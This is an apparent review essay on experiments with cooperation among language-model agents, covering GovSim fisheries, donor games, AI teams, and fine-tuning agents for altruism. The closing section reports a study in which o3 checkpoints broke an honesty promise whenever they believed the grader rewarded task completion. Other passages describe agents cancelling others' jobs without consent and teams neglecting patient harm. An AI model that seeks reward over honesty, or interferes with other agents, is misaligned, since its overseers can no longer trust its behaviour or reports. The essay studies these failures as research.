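*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that several later studies have adapted. Five agents, all running the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, the program announces the catches, and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good. When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, without shrinking the stock. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the lake with a pasture or a polluted river.

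Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs of twelve months in each version. Many of the weaker models emptied the resource in the first month. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource from running out for all twelve months in 8 of 15 runs.

Restraint in this game doesn't require much altruism. Five restrained agents end the year with 120 tons each, while five that empty the lake at once get 20 each. If four agents take 10 tons each in the first month and the fifth takes the remaining 60, the fifth still ends up with half of what it would have caught through restraint. Taking everything becomes the better choice only when fewer than six months remain, so causing a collapse in the first month is a mistake even for a selfish agent.

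Other results also suggest that the models failed to think ahead. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model how much it would harvest with no group involved, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' societies lasted. Societies survived four months longer on average when one sentence was added to the agents' memory, telling them that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues present the sentence as moral reasoning of the form "what if everybody does that?", but it also contains the sustainable limit. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version of GovSim that leaves the sentence out because it would give the agents the reasoning being tested.

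Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiments with three runs per set-up and confirmed that large models could sustain the lake's fish stock, while smaller ones needed the extra sentence. When they mixed a strong model with a weak one, they found that the strong model could lead the weak one to behave more like it.

Newer models do well in the basic game. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), GPT-5 preserved the resource in all five runs and harvested as much as the resource could sustain. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, also preserved the resource in all five runs. But the two small models lost it in every run of some of the study's other games, which had different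 rules. Unequal power may also make the resource harder to preserve. OpenAI's o3 preserved it in only two of five runs when one agent was a "king" who took an average of 42% of the remaining pool each round.

Piatti and colleagues also added an exploiter to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to establish a norm. The newcomer knew nothing of the norm and was instructed to maximise its own profit regardless of the others' welfare. The number of runs that lasted the year fell from 8 of 15 to 5, and the catch became much less equal. In at least one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. The experiment is a mild test of resistance to exploiters, since an agent that cares about its long-run profit has a reason to take less once it understands how fishing affects the lake.

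### Advice passed down the generations

Selection can act on prompts even when the weights are fixed. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents each write a strategy and then play a donor game. Every agent starts with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, half the agents decide how much of their wealth to give to a partner, who receives double that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a donor cannot expect its partner to repay it. But the donor sees what share of its wealth the partner last gave away, and the same for up to two earlier donors in the chain, so reputation can support indirect reciprocity.

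After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice and write their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's societies became much more generous in three runs but not in the other two. In the three successful runs, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its wealth on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. GPT-4o became less generous in all five runs. Results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and several runs improved before falling sharply. Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend some of their own wealth to destroy twice as much of a partner's. Claude's agents ended up richer with this option than without it, though they used it in fewer than one in a thousand encounters. Gemini's agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much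 poorer.

The successful strategies of Claude's agents became more elaborate over the generations. One agent in the first generation opened by giving 40%, while one in the tenth opened with 62% and then followed a weighted formula based on the last three donations in the chain. Selection could explain how the agents came to cooperate, but Vallinder and Hughes point out that the change could also arise if each model tends to rewrite advice in its own direction.

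Suppose the program chose survivors at random, and each new agent wrote a strategy 5 percentage points more generous than the average one it had read. Because half the population is new each generation, average giving would rise by 2.5 points a generation, from 50% to more than 72% by the tenth, without selection for generosity. The data are at least consistent with this, since new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents less so. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a design that can separate the effect of selection from the changes new agents introduce, using a neutral condition in which text passes between generations without selection.

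Ten generations is also very short compared with the runs of evolving strategies discussed earlier, where cooperation could last for hundreds of generations before it collapsed. The crashes in Gemini's runs suggest that cooperation among language models can collapse too.

### Differences between models

If a simulation mainly brings out what a model already tends to do, different models in the same world should behave differently. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) tested this in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* with 225 agents in nine city blocks that each hold up to 50. An agent's satisfaction peaks at 1 when its block is half full, with 25 residents. It drops by 0.04 for each resident below that number and by 0.02 for each resident above it.

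Total satisfaction is highest with 25 agents in each block, but agents in emptier blocks are tempted to move into full ones. An agent that moves from a block of 21 to a block of 25 raises its own satisfaction from 0.84 to 0.98 but lowers the other agents' combined satisfaction by 1.3. The opposite move lowers the agent's own satisfaction by 0.14 and raises the others' combined satisfaction by 1.3.

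Li and colleagues counted a move as altruistic if it raised the total without benefiting the mover, and as egoistic if it lowered the total without harming the mover. They also ran a version with a public message board, where agents could post and "like" anonymous messages.

| Model | Altruistic moves, no board | Altruistic moves, with board | Egoistic moves, no board | Egoistic moves, with board |
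|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 2.7% | 14.5% | 12.7% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 0% | 54.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 22.7% | 0% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 53.8% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0% | 0% |

The last three models reached the best possible distribution with or without the board. Li and colleagues call them altruistic optimizers and the first three adaptive egoists, meaning models that become more altruistic under social influence. The results don't fully fit these labels, since o3-mini made no altruistic moves with the board, and the board cut DeepSeek-V3.1's share of altruistic moves by four fifths.

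The percentages may also rest on few moves. Without the board, 53.8% of Gemini's moves were altruistic and another 38.5% benefited both the mover and the total, which match 7 and 5 moves out of 13. The prompt also asked agents to consider both their own satisfaction and the total, so a model that moved for the common good was partly following instructions. One Gemini agent posted that its move was "a small hit to my personal reward" and a big win for everyone. This post is evidence of how the model weighed two goals from its prompt, but much weaker evidence of an altruistic motive, since a model can write such a sentence whenever the prompt makes it appropriate.

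Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, compared the effect of the model with that of the character in the prompt. Their agents fish a shared lake, can punish one another, see how successful others have been and vote on a common norm. An agent that catches too little eventually starves, and the run ends at the first death or when the fish run out. Each round, the stock can regrow by at most 5% of the lake's capacity in the harsh version and 15% in the rich version.

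Gupta and colleagues first used simple rule-following agents, with 100 runs per condition. In the harsh world, groups of altruists, who took less, lasted longest. In the rich world, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones, some of which starved even though fish were plentiful.

They then replaced the rules with seven language models and gave each agent either a selfish starting belief or an altruistic one, such as preserving the lake for future generations. They ran each condition ten times and stopped at 50 rounds, because most populations in preliminary runs had collapsed by about then. Only the larger models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, reproduced the result that altruists last longer in the harsh world. Societies of smaller models collapsed early there with either starting belief. In the rich world, DeepSeek-R1's societies often reached the 50-round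 limit, while those of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o ended at around round 30 with either starting belief.

The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time in the rich world, and the mix of altruistic and selfish agents for 2%. In the harsh world, the mix had no clear effect of its own, though it mattered for some models. Writing "altruistic" into a prompt is therefore a weak way to control what a society does over many rounds. The results give little evidence about persistence beyond 50 rounds, even for DeepSeek-R1.

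### Prompted moral types

Zhou, Tang and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion after putting competing moral characters into one society. Their paper, *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (2026), which also appeared as *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to simulate prehistoric hunter-gatherers. The agents can gather plants, hunt large animals together, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. The prompt gives each agent one of four moral types. Universal agents help everyone and harm no one, even when exploited. Reciprocal agents help those who treat others as they do, kin-focused agents help only their family, and selfish agents help nobody.

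Each run began with two agents of each type and lasted up to 80 steps. Zhou and colleagues ran a baseline with plenty of food and visible moral types, and three variations. One made food scarce, one halved the opportunities to talk before acting, and one hid the agents' types from one another. The table shows in how many runs each type still had living members at the end:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
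|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The results don't fully support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that selection strongly disfavoured selfishness in every setting. Selfish agents had the worst record overall, surviving in 4 of 20 runs, but in the baseline they survived as often as reciprocal agents, and in two settings they outlasted the kin-focused ones.

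The most surprising result is that universal helpers succeeded when types were hidden. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the burden of moral judgement. Reciprocal agents had to work out whom to trust and sometimes shut out good partners by mistake. Universal agents did not need to judge anyone, and nobody mistook them for enemies, so they quickly gained a good reputation. But reducing talk also made it harder to judge others, and in that setting reciprocal agents led by three runs to two. The result for hidden types depends on four runs. Universal agents survived in half of the 16 runs in the other settings, and at that rate they would survive all four by chance about one time in 16.

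In older models, indiscriminate helpers usually lose to defectors or to agents that help only their own group. Several features of the hunter-gatherer world protected them from losing in this way.

Children always inherit their parents' type. Once the last selfish agent has died, no new one can appear, so a society of universal helpers never faces the rare defector that ruins such societies in theory. Newborns also usually need food from a parent to survive, and Zhou and colleagues define selfish agents as parents who do not provide it, a handicap that has little to do with how those agents treat strangers. Unlike a donor in the donation game, an agent that joins a hunt often benefits directly, because big animals are easier to hunt in a group.

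The selfish agents were also bad at exploiting others. When food was scarce, they attacked each other first because they identified other selfish agents as rivals. Zhou and colleagues describe this "self-purging" as a product of realistic reasoning. It could equally come from how the model portrays selfish characters, who are often violent and short-sighted in human writing. Before each action, a reflection step prompts the model to check whether it is being faithful to its moral type. This may discourage the more dangerous strategy of behaving like a universal helper until it is advantageous to stop.

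Zhou and colleagues state that the individual agents are following instructions, and that their finding concerns which type comes to dominate. They repeated the baseline with two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, and kin-focused agents dominated most often in all three. They report no such check for the hidden-type setting. They also reworded the prompts twice and found that another model could still recognise the agents' types from their behaviour about as well as before, but this does not show that the same types would survive. A stronger test of universal altruism would let types mutate, run for many more generations, and include selfish agents instructed to appear helpful.

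### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Agents can also fail to prevent harm when none of them has a selfish goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. Both had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. These goals conflict. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so the budget covers treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 patients had sepsis.

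Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times, using five of Anthropic's models. Teams generally saved more money than single agents but missed more patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. How a model behaved alone was therefore a poor guide to how it behaved in a team, and its gap on one task did not predict its gap on the other.

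Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Each programmer in the team wrote one piece of the software. Teams tested the whole system on real data less often, so they were less likely to notice that it would let patients die. Programmers who did notice were more likely to treat the problem as someone else's responsibility.

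To measure how much this mattered, Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether any agent in a run tested the whole system, discovered harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team. Adjusting for those three behaviours shrank the difference by 84%, to 4 points. The link was much weaker in the news task, where it held consistently for only one model. Another language model labelled the behaviours, and it had information about how each run ended, which could have biased its labels.

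The experiments with different team designs are firmer evidence, because the researchers varied the designs themselves. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, worked better. The most reliable design combined this with a written safety specification from the manager. The models' weights were the same in every design, so something in the arrangement of the team suppressed or brought out the concern for patients.

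*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people, which is closer to a social dilemma. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent that runs jobs on a shared computing budget too small for everyone. Agents can message one another and cancel one another's jobs. In the comparison condition, a single coordinator handles all the researchers' requests instead.

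Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value of completed work, compared with 64% for the coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 12% compared with 32%. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and the share for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 82% to 25%. This bears directly on whether agents keep helping as teams grow, though the larger teams also had different jobs and budgets.

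Opus 5 agents never shut down another agent's jobs without consent, while the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A researcher who judged the societies by total output would have ranked the more considerate behaviour lower.

Part of the teams' poor record comes from how they exchange information. In a setting where personal assistants place a group order, one person makes a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. The message almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but often only after that agent had committed, too late to take the request into account. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 46% succeeded without any change,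 and 73% succeeded with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

Instructions mattered as much in a simulated clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient means moving another patient's appointment. Opus 5 teams dealt properly with both patients in about 70% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives, and book before ending the call. With these instructions, the teams succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 84% for the coordinator.

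### Familiar games and small changes of wording

A language model's training data includes descriptions of many of these experiments. The Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat and the overfished lake are standard textbook examples, and the textbooks explain what a wise group would do. Models that show restraint in GovSim may therefore be repeating an answer from their training data. Vallinder and Hughes warn that a given game may be better represented in one model's training data than in another's, which could explain some of the difference between Claude and GPT-4o. Cannell's plan excludes such models partly because they could recognise that they are being tested.

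Gupta and colleagues tried to limit recall by not telling agents how their actions produced payoffs, so agents had to work this out from results. This makes it harder to recite a solution, but a shared fishery with a collapsing stock is still recognisable. Another check on recall is to change the story. The models that Piatti and colleagues tested did better with fish than with sheep or river pollution, although the arithmetic was identical. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier to reason about because it involves only one quantity. The models may instead have done better because economists have written most about the fishing version, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Curvo and colleagues went further and turned the resource into rubbish that housemates have to clear away, while keeping the same mathematics. A model that shares fish but leaves the rubbish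 to others would have learned something about fishing stories but little about cooperation in general.

Small additions to a prompt can change what a society does. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents divided their requests between options with limited capacity, and could complete at most eight jobs. Groups running a model called Sol completed 6 jobs on average. They completed 5.1 when every agent's prompt contained the same number, and 7.3 when each agent's number was different. Across all groups, agents requested the main option almost equally often in both cases, but different numbers led identical agents within each group to make different choices.

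Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 GPT agents a choice of two roads and a tip about which to take. A one-sentence warning that others might follow the tip too made the agents crowd onto one road and raised the average journey from 64 minutes to 95. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching, so neither selfishness nor altruism explains the jam. The agents had the same weights, read nearly the same text, and reached the same conclusion at the same time.

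In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. An observer who saw only the journey times might have thought the agents were giving way to the people.

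## Language models trained to cooperate and then tested elsewhere

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on a narrower set of examples or rewards. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights, so whatever the model learns stays with it in other settings. Studies that fine-tune a model to cooperate and then test it elsewhere are the closest existing evidence on Cannell's proposal.

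### Learning from a simulated society

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*. They ran three simulated societies, each with 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid and each using a different OpenAI model. An agent received a contentious question from a stock of 9,662, wrote an answer and showed it to its neighbours. The neighbours rated the answer and explained their ratings, and the agent then revised it. A separate model rated how well the answers fitted social values and how engaging they were.

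These exchanges produced 169,000 training examples. Liu and colleagues used them to train a small model that had taken no part in the simulation. It learned to prefer highly rated answers, then to criticise answers, and finally to turn bad answers into good ones. To teach the preference, they minimised

J<sub>best</sub> + λ Σ max(J<sub>best</sub> − J<sub>i</sub> + (r<sub>best</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>)M, 0)

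where r is an answer's rating and J measures how unlikely the model is to write it. Training makes the best answer more likely and every other answer less likely, until the gap between them reaches M times the difference in rating. An answer rated three points below the best therefore needs three times the gap of an answer rated one point below.

The trained model beat models trained by existing methods on six text benchmarks. In some, it had to choose the moral action in a short story or the true answer to a question. In one, a bad answer was added to the question to mislead it.

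The agents in this society discussed moral questions and revised their answers to suit their neighbours, but none gave anything up for another. Liu and colleagues compare these revisions to the way people adjust their behaviour to make a good impression. The benchmarks tested what the model wrote, not how it treated other agents. The study therefore supports using simulated societies to generate training text, but it has little bearing on altruism.

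### Moral rewards in small games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a very small language model, the two-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2, on its conduct in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It played mostly against tit-for-tat. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner got 0. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never named the game, to make it harder for the model to repeat a textbook answer.

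Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

| Reward | What the model receives each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points |
| Utilitarian | Its own points plus its opponent's |
| Rule-based | −3 if it defects against an opponent that cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Combined | Its own points, minus 3 if it breaks the rule |

The selfish model learned to defect. Against tit-for-tat, defecting earns 1 point a round and steady cooperation earns 3, so the model did badly even by selfish standards. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate, and the rule-based model almost never defected against a cooperator. Some models were trained on a selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. In later tests, they played much like models trained only on the moral reward.

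To see whether the lessons carried over, Tennant and colleagues had the models play four other games against an opponent that moved at random, with the moves renamed "action3" and "action4". The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time in every game. Whether that served its goal can be worked out from the payoffs. The table shows the two players' average combined points per round:

| Game | If the model cooperates | If it defects |
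|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (training) | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 |

A model that maximises the combined score and a model that always picks the "cooperate" move behave alike in the first three games, and the fourth does not distinguish them either. They differ only in Defective Coordination, where both players do best by choosing the move labelled "defect". The utilitarian model still cooperated there, which lowered both players' scores. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it had learned a bias towards cooperating from a game where cooperation was always best, or that it could not take its opponent's previous move into account.

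The rule-based model kept to its rule in all five games and usually defected after the other player did. That gives it some protection against exploiters, which the utilitarian model lacks. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but may have made models easier to exploit.

Further checks showed how much the learning depended on the prompt's wording. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model looked highly moral and the moral ones looked worse, because each kept choosing the word it had learned to choose. With new labels, reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table also made the selfish model look more cooperative than the moral ones. When the prompt described flatmates deciding whether to clean the house and gave no payoffs, the models' choices became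 more random, though they still tended towards the behaviour each model had been trained to show.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the moral lesson generalises. Two later studies tested less similar situations. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that moral rewards lowered a larger model's accuracy on written ethics questions from 78.0% to 66.5%, but made it better at resisting hostile instructions that pushed it towards harmful choices in short stories. This is another reason not to judge altruism from benchmarks like those Liu and colleagues used, since a model's answers about morality can get worse while its choices improve.

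*Pedagogical Games* gives the most encouraging evidence of transfer. Models trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games, without any moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, not on two-player games of reciprocity, and only when the game's difficulty suited the model's ability. Training on two-player games may not have transferred because a model can master them by copying its partner, while public goods games give it more practice in weighing effects on several others. The result supports Cannell's hope that concern learned in one world can reach another, but it also shows that whether anything carries over can depend on the choice of training world.

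### Learning among exploiters

A released model may keep learning from its own successes. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues examined how this affects cooperation by training several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player games. Each model learned only from its own score. The models tended to cooperate at first, but in every game their scores fell to the level of greedy play.

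In one of the games, two greedy players score less on average than two considerate ones. The players claim shares of hats, books and balls, which may be worth 10 points each to one player and 1 each to the other. If their claims add up to more than there is, the program divides the items in proportion to the claims. If both players claim all of ten hats, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other. If the player who values the hats less claims none, the other gets 100 points. When the roles alternate, two considerate players average 50 points each per round and two greedy ones 27.5, but in any single round the player who claims none gives up 5 points.

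For language models, this result supports the earlier prediction that cooperation fades when agents keep learning only from their own reward. The greedy models could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, which cooperated against its own interest when it ran with little reasoning.

Piche and colleagues then tried a method called Advantage Alignment, which belongs to the same family as LOLA, the partner-shaping algorithm described earlier. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A<sup>1</sup>. Advantage Alignment reinforces it in proportion to

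A<sup>1</sup><sub>t</sub> + βγ A<sup>2</sup><sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>k&lt;t</sub> γ<sup>t−k</sup> A<sup>1</sup><sub>k</sub>

where A<sup>2</sup> is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ makes recent rounds count for more. The sum records how well the game has recently gone for the agent. If it is positive, training reinforces actions that benefit the partner. If it is negative, training reinforces actions that harm the partner. The agent therefore learns to reward good treatment and punish bad.

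Models trained this way cooperated in all three games and resisted greedy opponents. Piche and colleagues also froze one such model and trained a selfish opponent against it. The opponent failed to exploit the model and learned to cooperate instead. This is much better evidence of resistance to exploiters than a test with a few fixed defectors, but it covers only two players at a time. The cooperation is also strategic, because the training gives weight to the partner's gain only to the extent that the agent itself has been doing well. That gives no reason to expect the agent to help a partner who can offer nothing.

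*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes models trained on games such as Avalon, in which some players hide whose side they are on. The models became particularly good at inferring hidden roles and predicting what others would do, and how their social behaviour changed depended on the reward. Cannell's agents would need the same skills before they could help anyone, but they could also use those skills to exploit others.

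### One trained agent among untrained ones

If cooperation can spread by conversation, developers might not need to train every agent. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *You Only Align Once* (2026), using a game between two teams of five agents. In each of ten rounds, the members of each team speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. Both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. In three of the rounds, the points are multiplied by three, five and ten respectively.

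Cooperating in an ordinary round lowers a team's own score by 3 and raises its rival's by 9, the same ratio as in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Hsing and colleagues state that the rival always defected in the main experiments. Against such a rival, a team that always cooperates ends with −150 points and the rival with 150. If the team always defects, both end with −75. Measured by the team's own points, cooperation with this rival is therefore altruistic in the behavioural sense.

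The trained agent was a version of the open model Qwen3-14B. It learned by imitating examples that a stronger model, Kimi-K2, wrote while playing 10,000 games. The instructions required Kimi-K2 to make an argument about the good of both teams and vote to cooperate, even after being exploited. Hsing and colleagues discarded examples that argued for retaliation.

Teams of five untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds on three stories not used in training. Replacing one of them with a trained agent raised this to 62.2%, and teams of five trained agents cooperated in 95.6%. Training on general reasoning examples had almost no such effect, so the cooperative content of the examples mattered.

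The instructions in the new stories weaken the case for altruism. In two of the stories, about tariffs and computer memory, the agents' stated main objective is the combined result for both sides. In the third, it is the "maximum total points", which could mean the same thing. Agents that cooperate are therefore following instructions, while untrained agents that defect are to some extent failing to follow them. There is also some doubt about whether the rival always defected. Against a team that always defects, the combined score can never rise above zero, and it can reach zero only if the other team always cooperates. Yet some teams that cooperated in only half their rounds averaged a combined score of zero, so at least those teams must have faced a different rival.

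Hsing and colleagues attribute the spread of cooperation to persuasion. When they let the trained agents state a recommendation but not argue for it, cooperation fell from 62% to 38% in teams with one trained agent and from 98% to 50% in teams with four. Four trained agents could outvote the fifth team member, so some of them must often have voted to defect when they could not argue. The restriction changed how the trained agents voted as well as what their teammates heard, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

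The same method can also spread defection. A single agent trained on arguments for defecting reduced cooperation among untrained agents running Meta's LLaMA model from 62% to 13%. Hsing and colleagues did not report what happens when a team includes both an agent that argues for cooperation and one that argues for defection.

Cooperation partly persisted after the trained agents were removed. In teams that had reached steady cooperation, replacing the only trained agent with an untrained one lowered the cooperation rate from 92.6% to 64.3%. In teams with three trained agents, replacing them lowered it from 100% to 82.5%. Cooperation persisted almost fully in stories about a pandemic and AI safety, but much less in the abstract game. However, the games had only ten rounds, and the agents could still see the outcomes that the trained agents had helped to produce.

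A single trained agent had more effect in larger teams. Hsing and colleagues ran each combination five times, with these rates of cooperation:

| Team size | Tariffs: none trained | Tariffs: one trained | Memory: none trained | Memory: one trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 36% | 38% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 98% | 42% | 100% |
| 15 | 52% | 100% | 60% | 98% |

This is good evidence of stability as the number of agents grows in a meeting where everyone hears every speaker. Real societies are rarely like that. A second experiment, in which agents met in pairs, gave weaker results.

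Hsing and colleagues put their trained model, without further training, into Sugarscape, a simulated world in which agents gather sugar and spice and die if they run out of either. Half the agents use up sugar quickly and half use up spice quickly, so they depend on trade. One population of 100 agents ran the trained model, and another of 100 ran the untrained model. Every agent had the same instruction to exploit others and maximise its own wealth. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for the untrained agents, and 85% of them survived to old age, compared with 13%.

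The result shows that the training changed behaviour in a very different world, despite a hostile prompt. The trained agents met only one another, so the comparison did not test whether they could cope with untrained exploiters.

Trade is also weak evidence of altruism because both sides gain from it. Suppose two agents each hold 60 units of sugar and 60 of spice. One uses 4 spice and 1 sugar per time step, and the other uses 4 sugar and 1 spice. Without trading or gathering, each runs out of what it needs most after 15 steps. If they swap 36 sugar for 36 spice, both last 24 steps. A selfish agent that understood its situation would make this trade, and would keep its word if cheating would drive away future partners. The trained agents died with three times the wealth of the untrained ones, so they were much better at the goal set in the exploiter prompt.

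The trained agents may sometimes have acted generously, since either side could break an agreement after making it. But the completion rate does not distinguish generous terms from hard bargains. The agents also kept a score of their own moral leaning, from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism). The trained agents started at −0.8 and rose by only 0.046 on average.

In other runs, Hsing and colleagues did mix trained and untrained agents, but the untrained agents had neutral prompts and the trained ones had altruistic prompts. Trades between the two kinds succeeded about 80% of the time. Trades among the neutral agents succeeded 34.8% of the time with no altruists present, 34.5% when altruists made up 20% of the population, 30.2% at 40%, and 38.2% at 50%. Neutral agents traded well with altruists but learned little from them about trading with one another, although they did improve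 late in the run when half the population was altruistic. It would be more informative to place a few of these trained agents among many untrained exploiters, but nobody has yet reported that experiment.

### Pleasing the grader

The two explanations so far for good behaviour after training are concern for the outcome and a habit attached to particular words or stories. A capable model might also behave well because it has learned to work out what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its conduct depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model helps as long as the grader rewards helping.

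To tell the difference, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. None of the documents describes how AI systems behave, so the models have no examples to imitate. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model trained only on documents about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing, and comply to please them rather than the grader.

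They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
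|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version would have seemed very honest to a researcher who tested it only when it believed honesty would be rewarded. The same trend appeared, though less strongly, in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader over users and leaders more often as training went on. Its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

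These experiments concern coding and honesty, not social dilemmas, and the models lacked the safety training that a released model gets. They do not show that the cooperative models described above were reward-seeking. Hsing and colleagues' model learned by imitating text and received no reward, and the tiny model that Tennant and colleagues trained probably had no concept of a grader. A habit of picking certain words better explains the tiny model's results. Reward-seeking becomes a more serious possibility when developers train a highly capable model by reinforcement, as they would to build a powerful altruistic AI.

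### Would more varied worlds help?

Training in many different worlds is a natural remedy for narrow habits. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes spread over 100 worlds. A trick that works in only one world earns reward in about 100 episodes, while a disposition that works everywhere earns it in all 10,000. Variety should therefore favour general altruism over habits such as always choosing "action1". *Pedagogical Games* provides some evidence that the right games can teach something general.

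But a model can also score well in many environments by working out what the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it, because it works so widely. They argue that a wider range of training situations may not remove it, since a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model with the intended goals. If they are right, adding training worlds could favour reward-seeking as much as it favours altruism.

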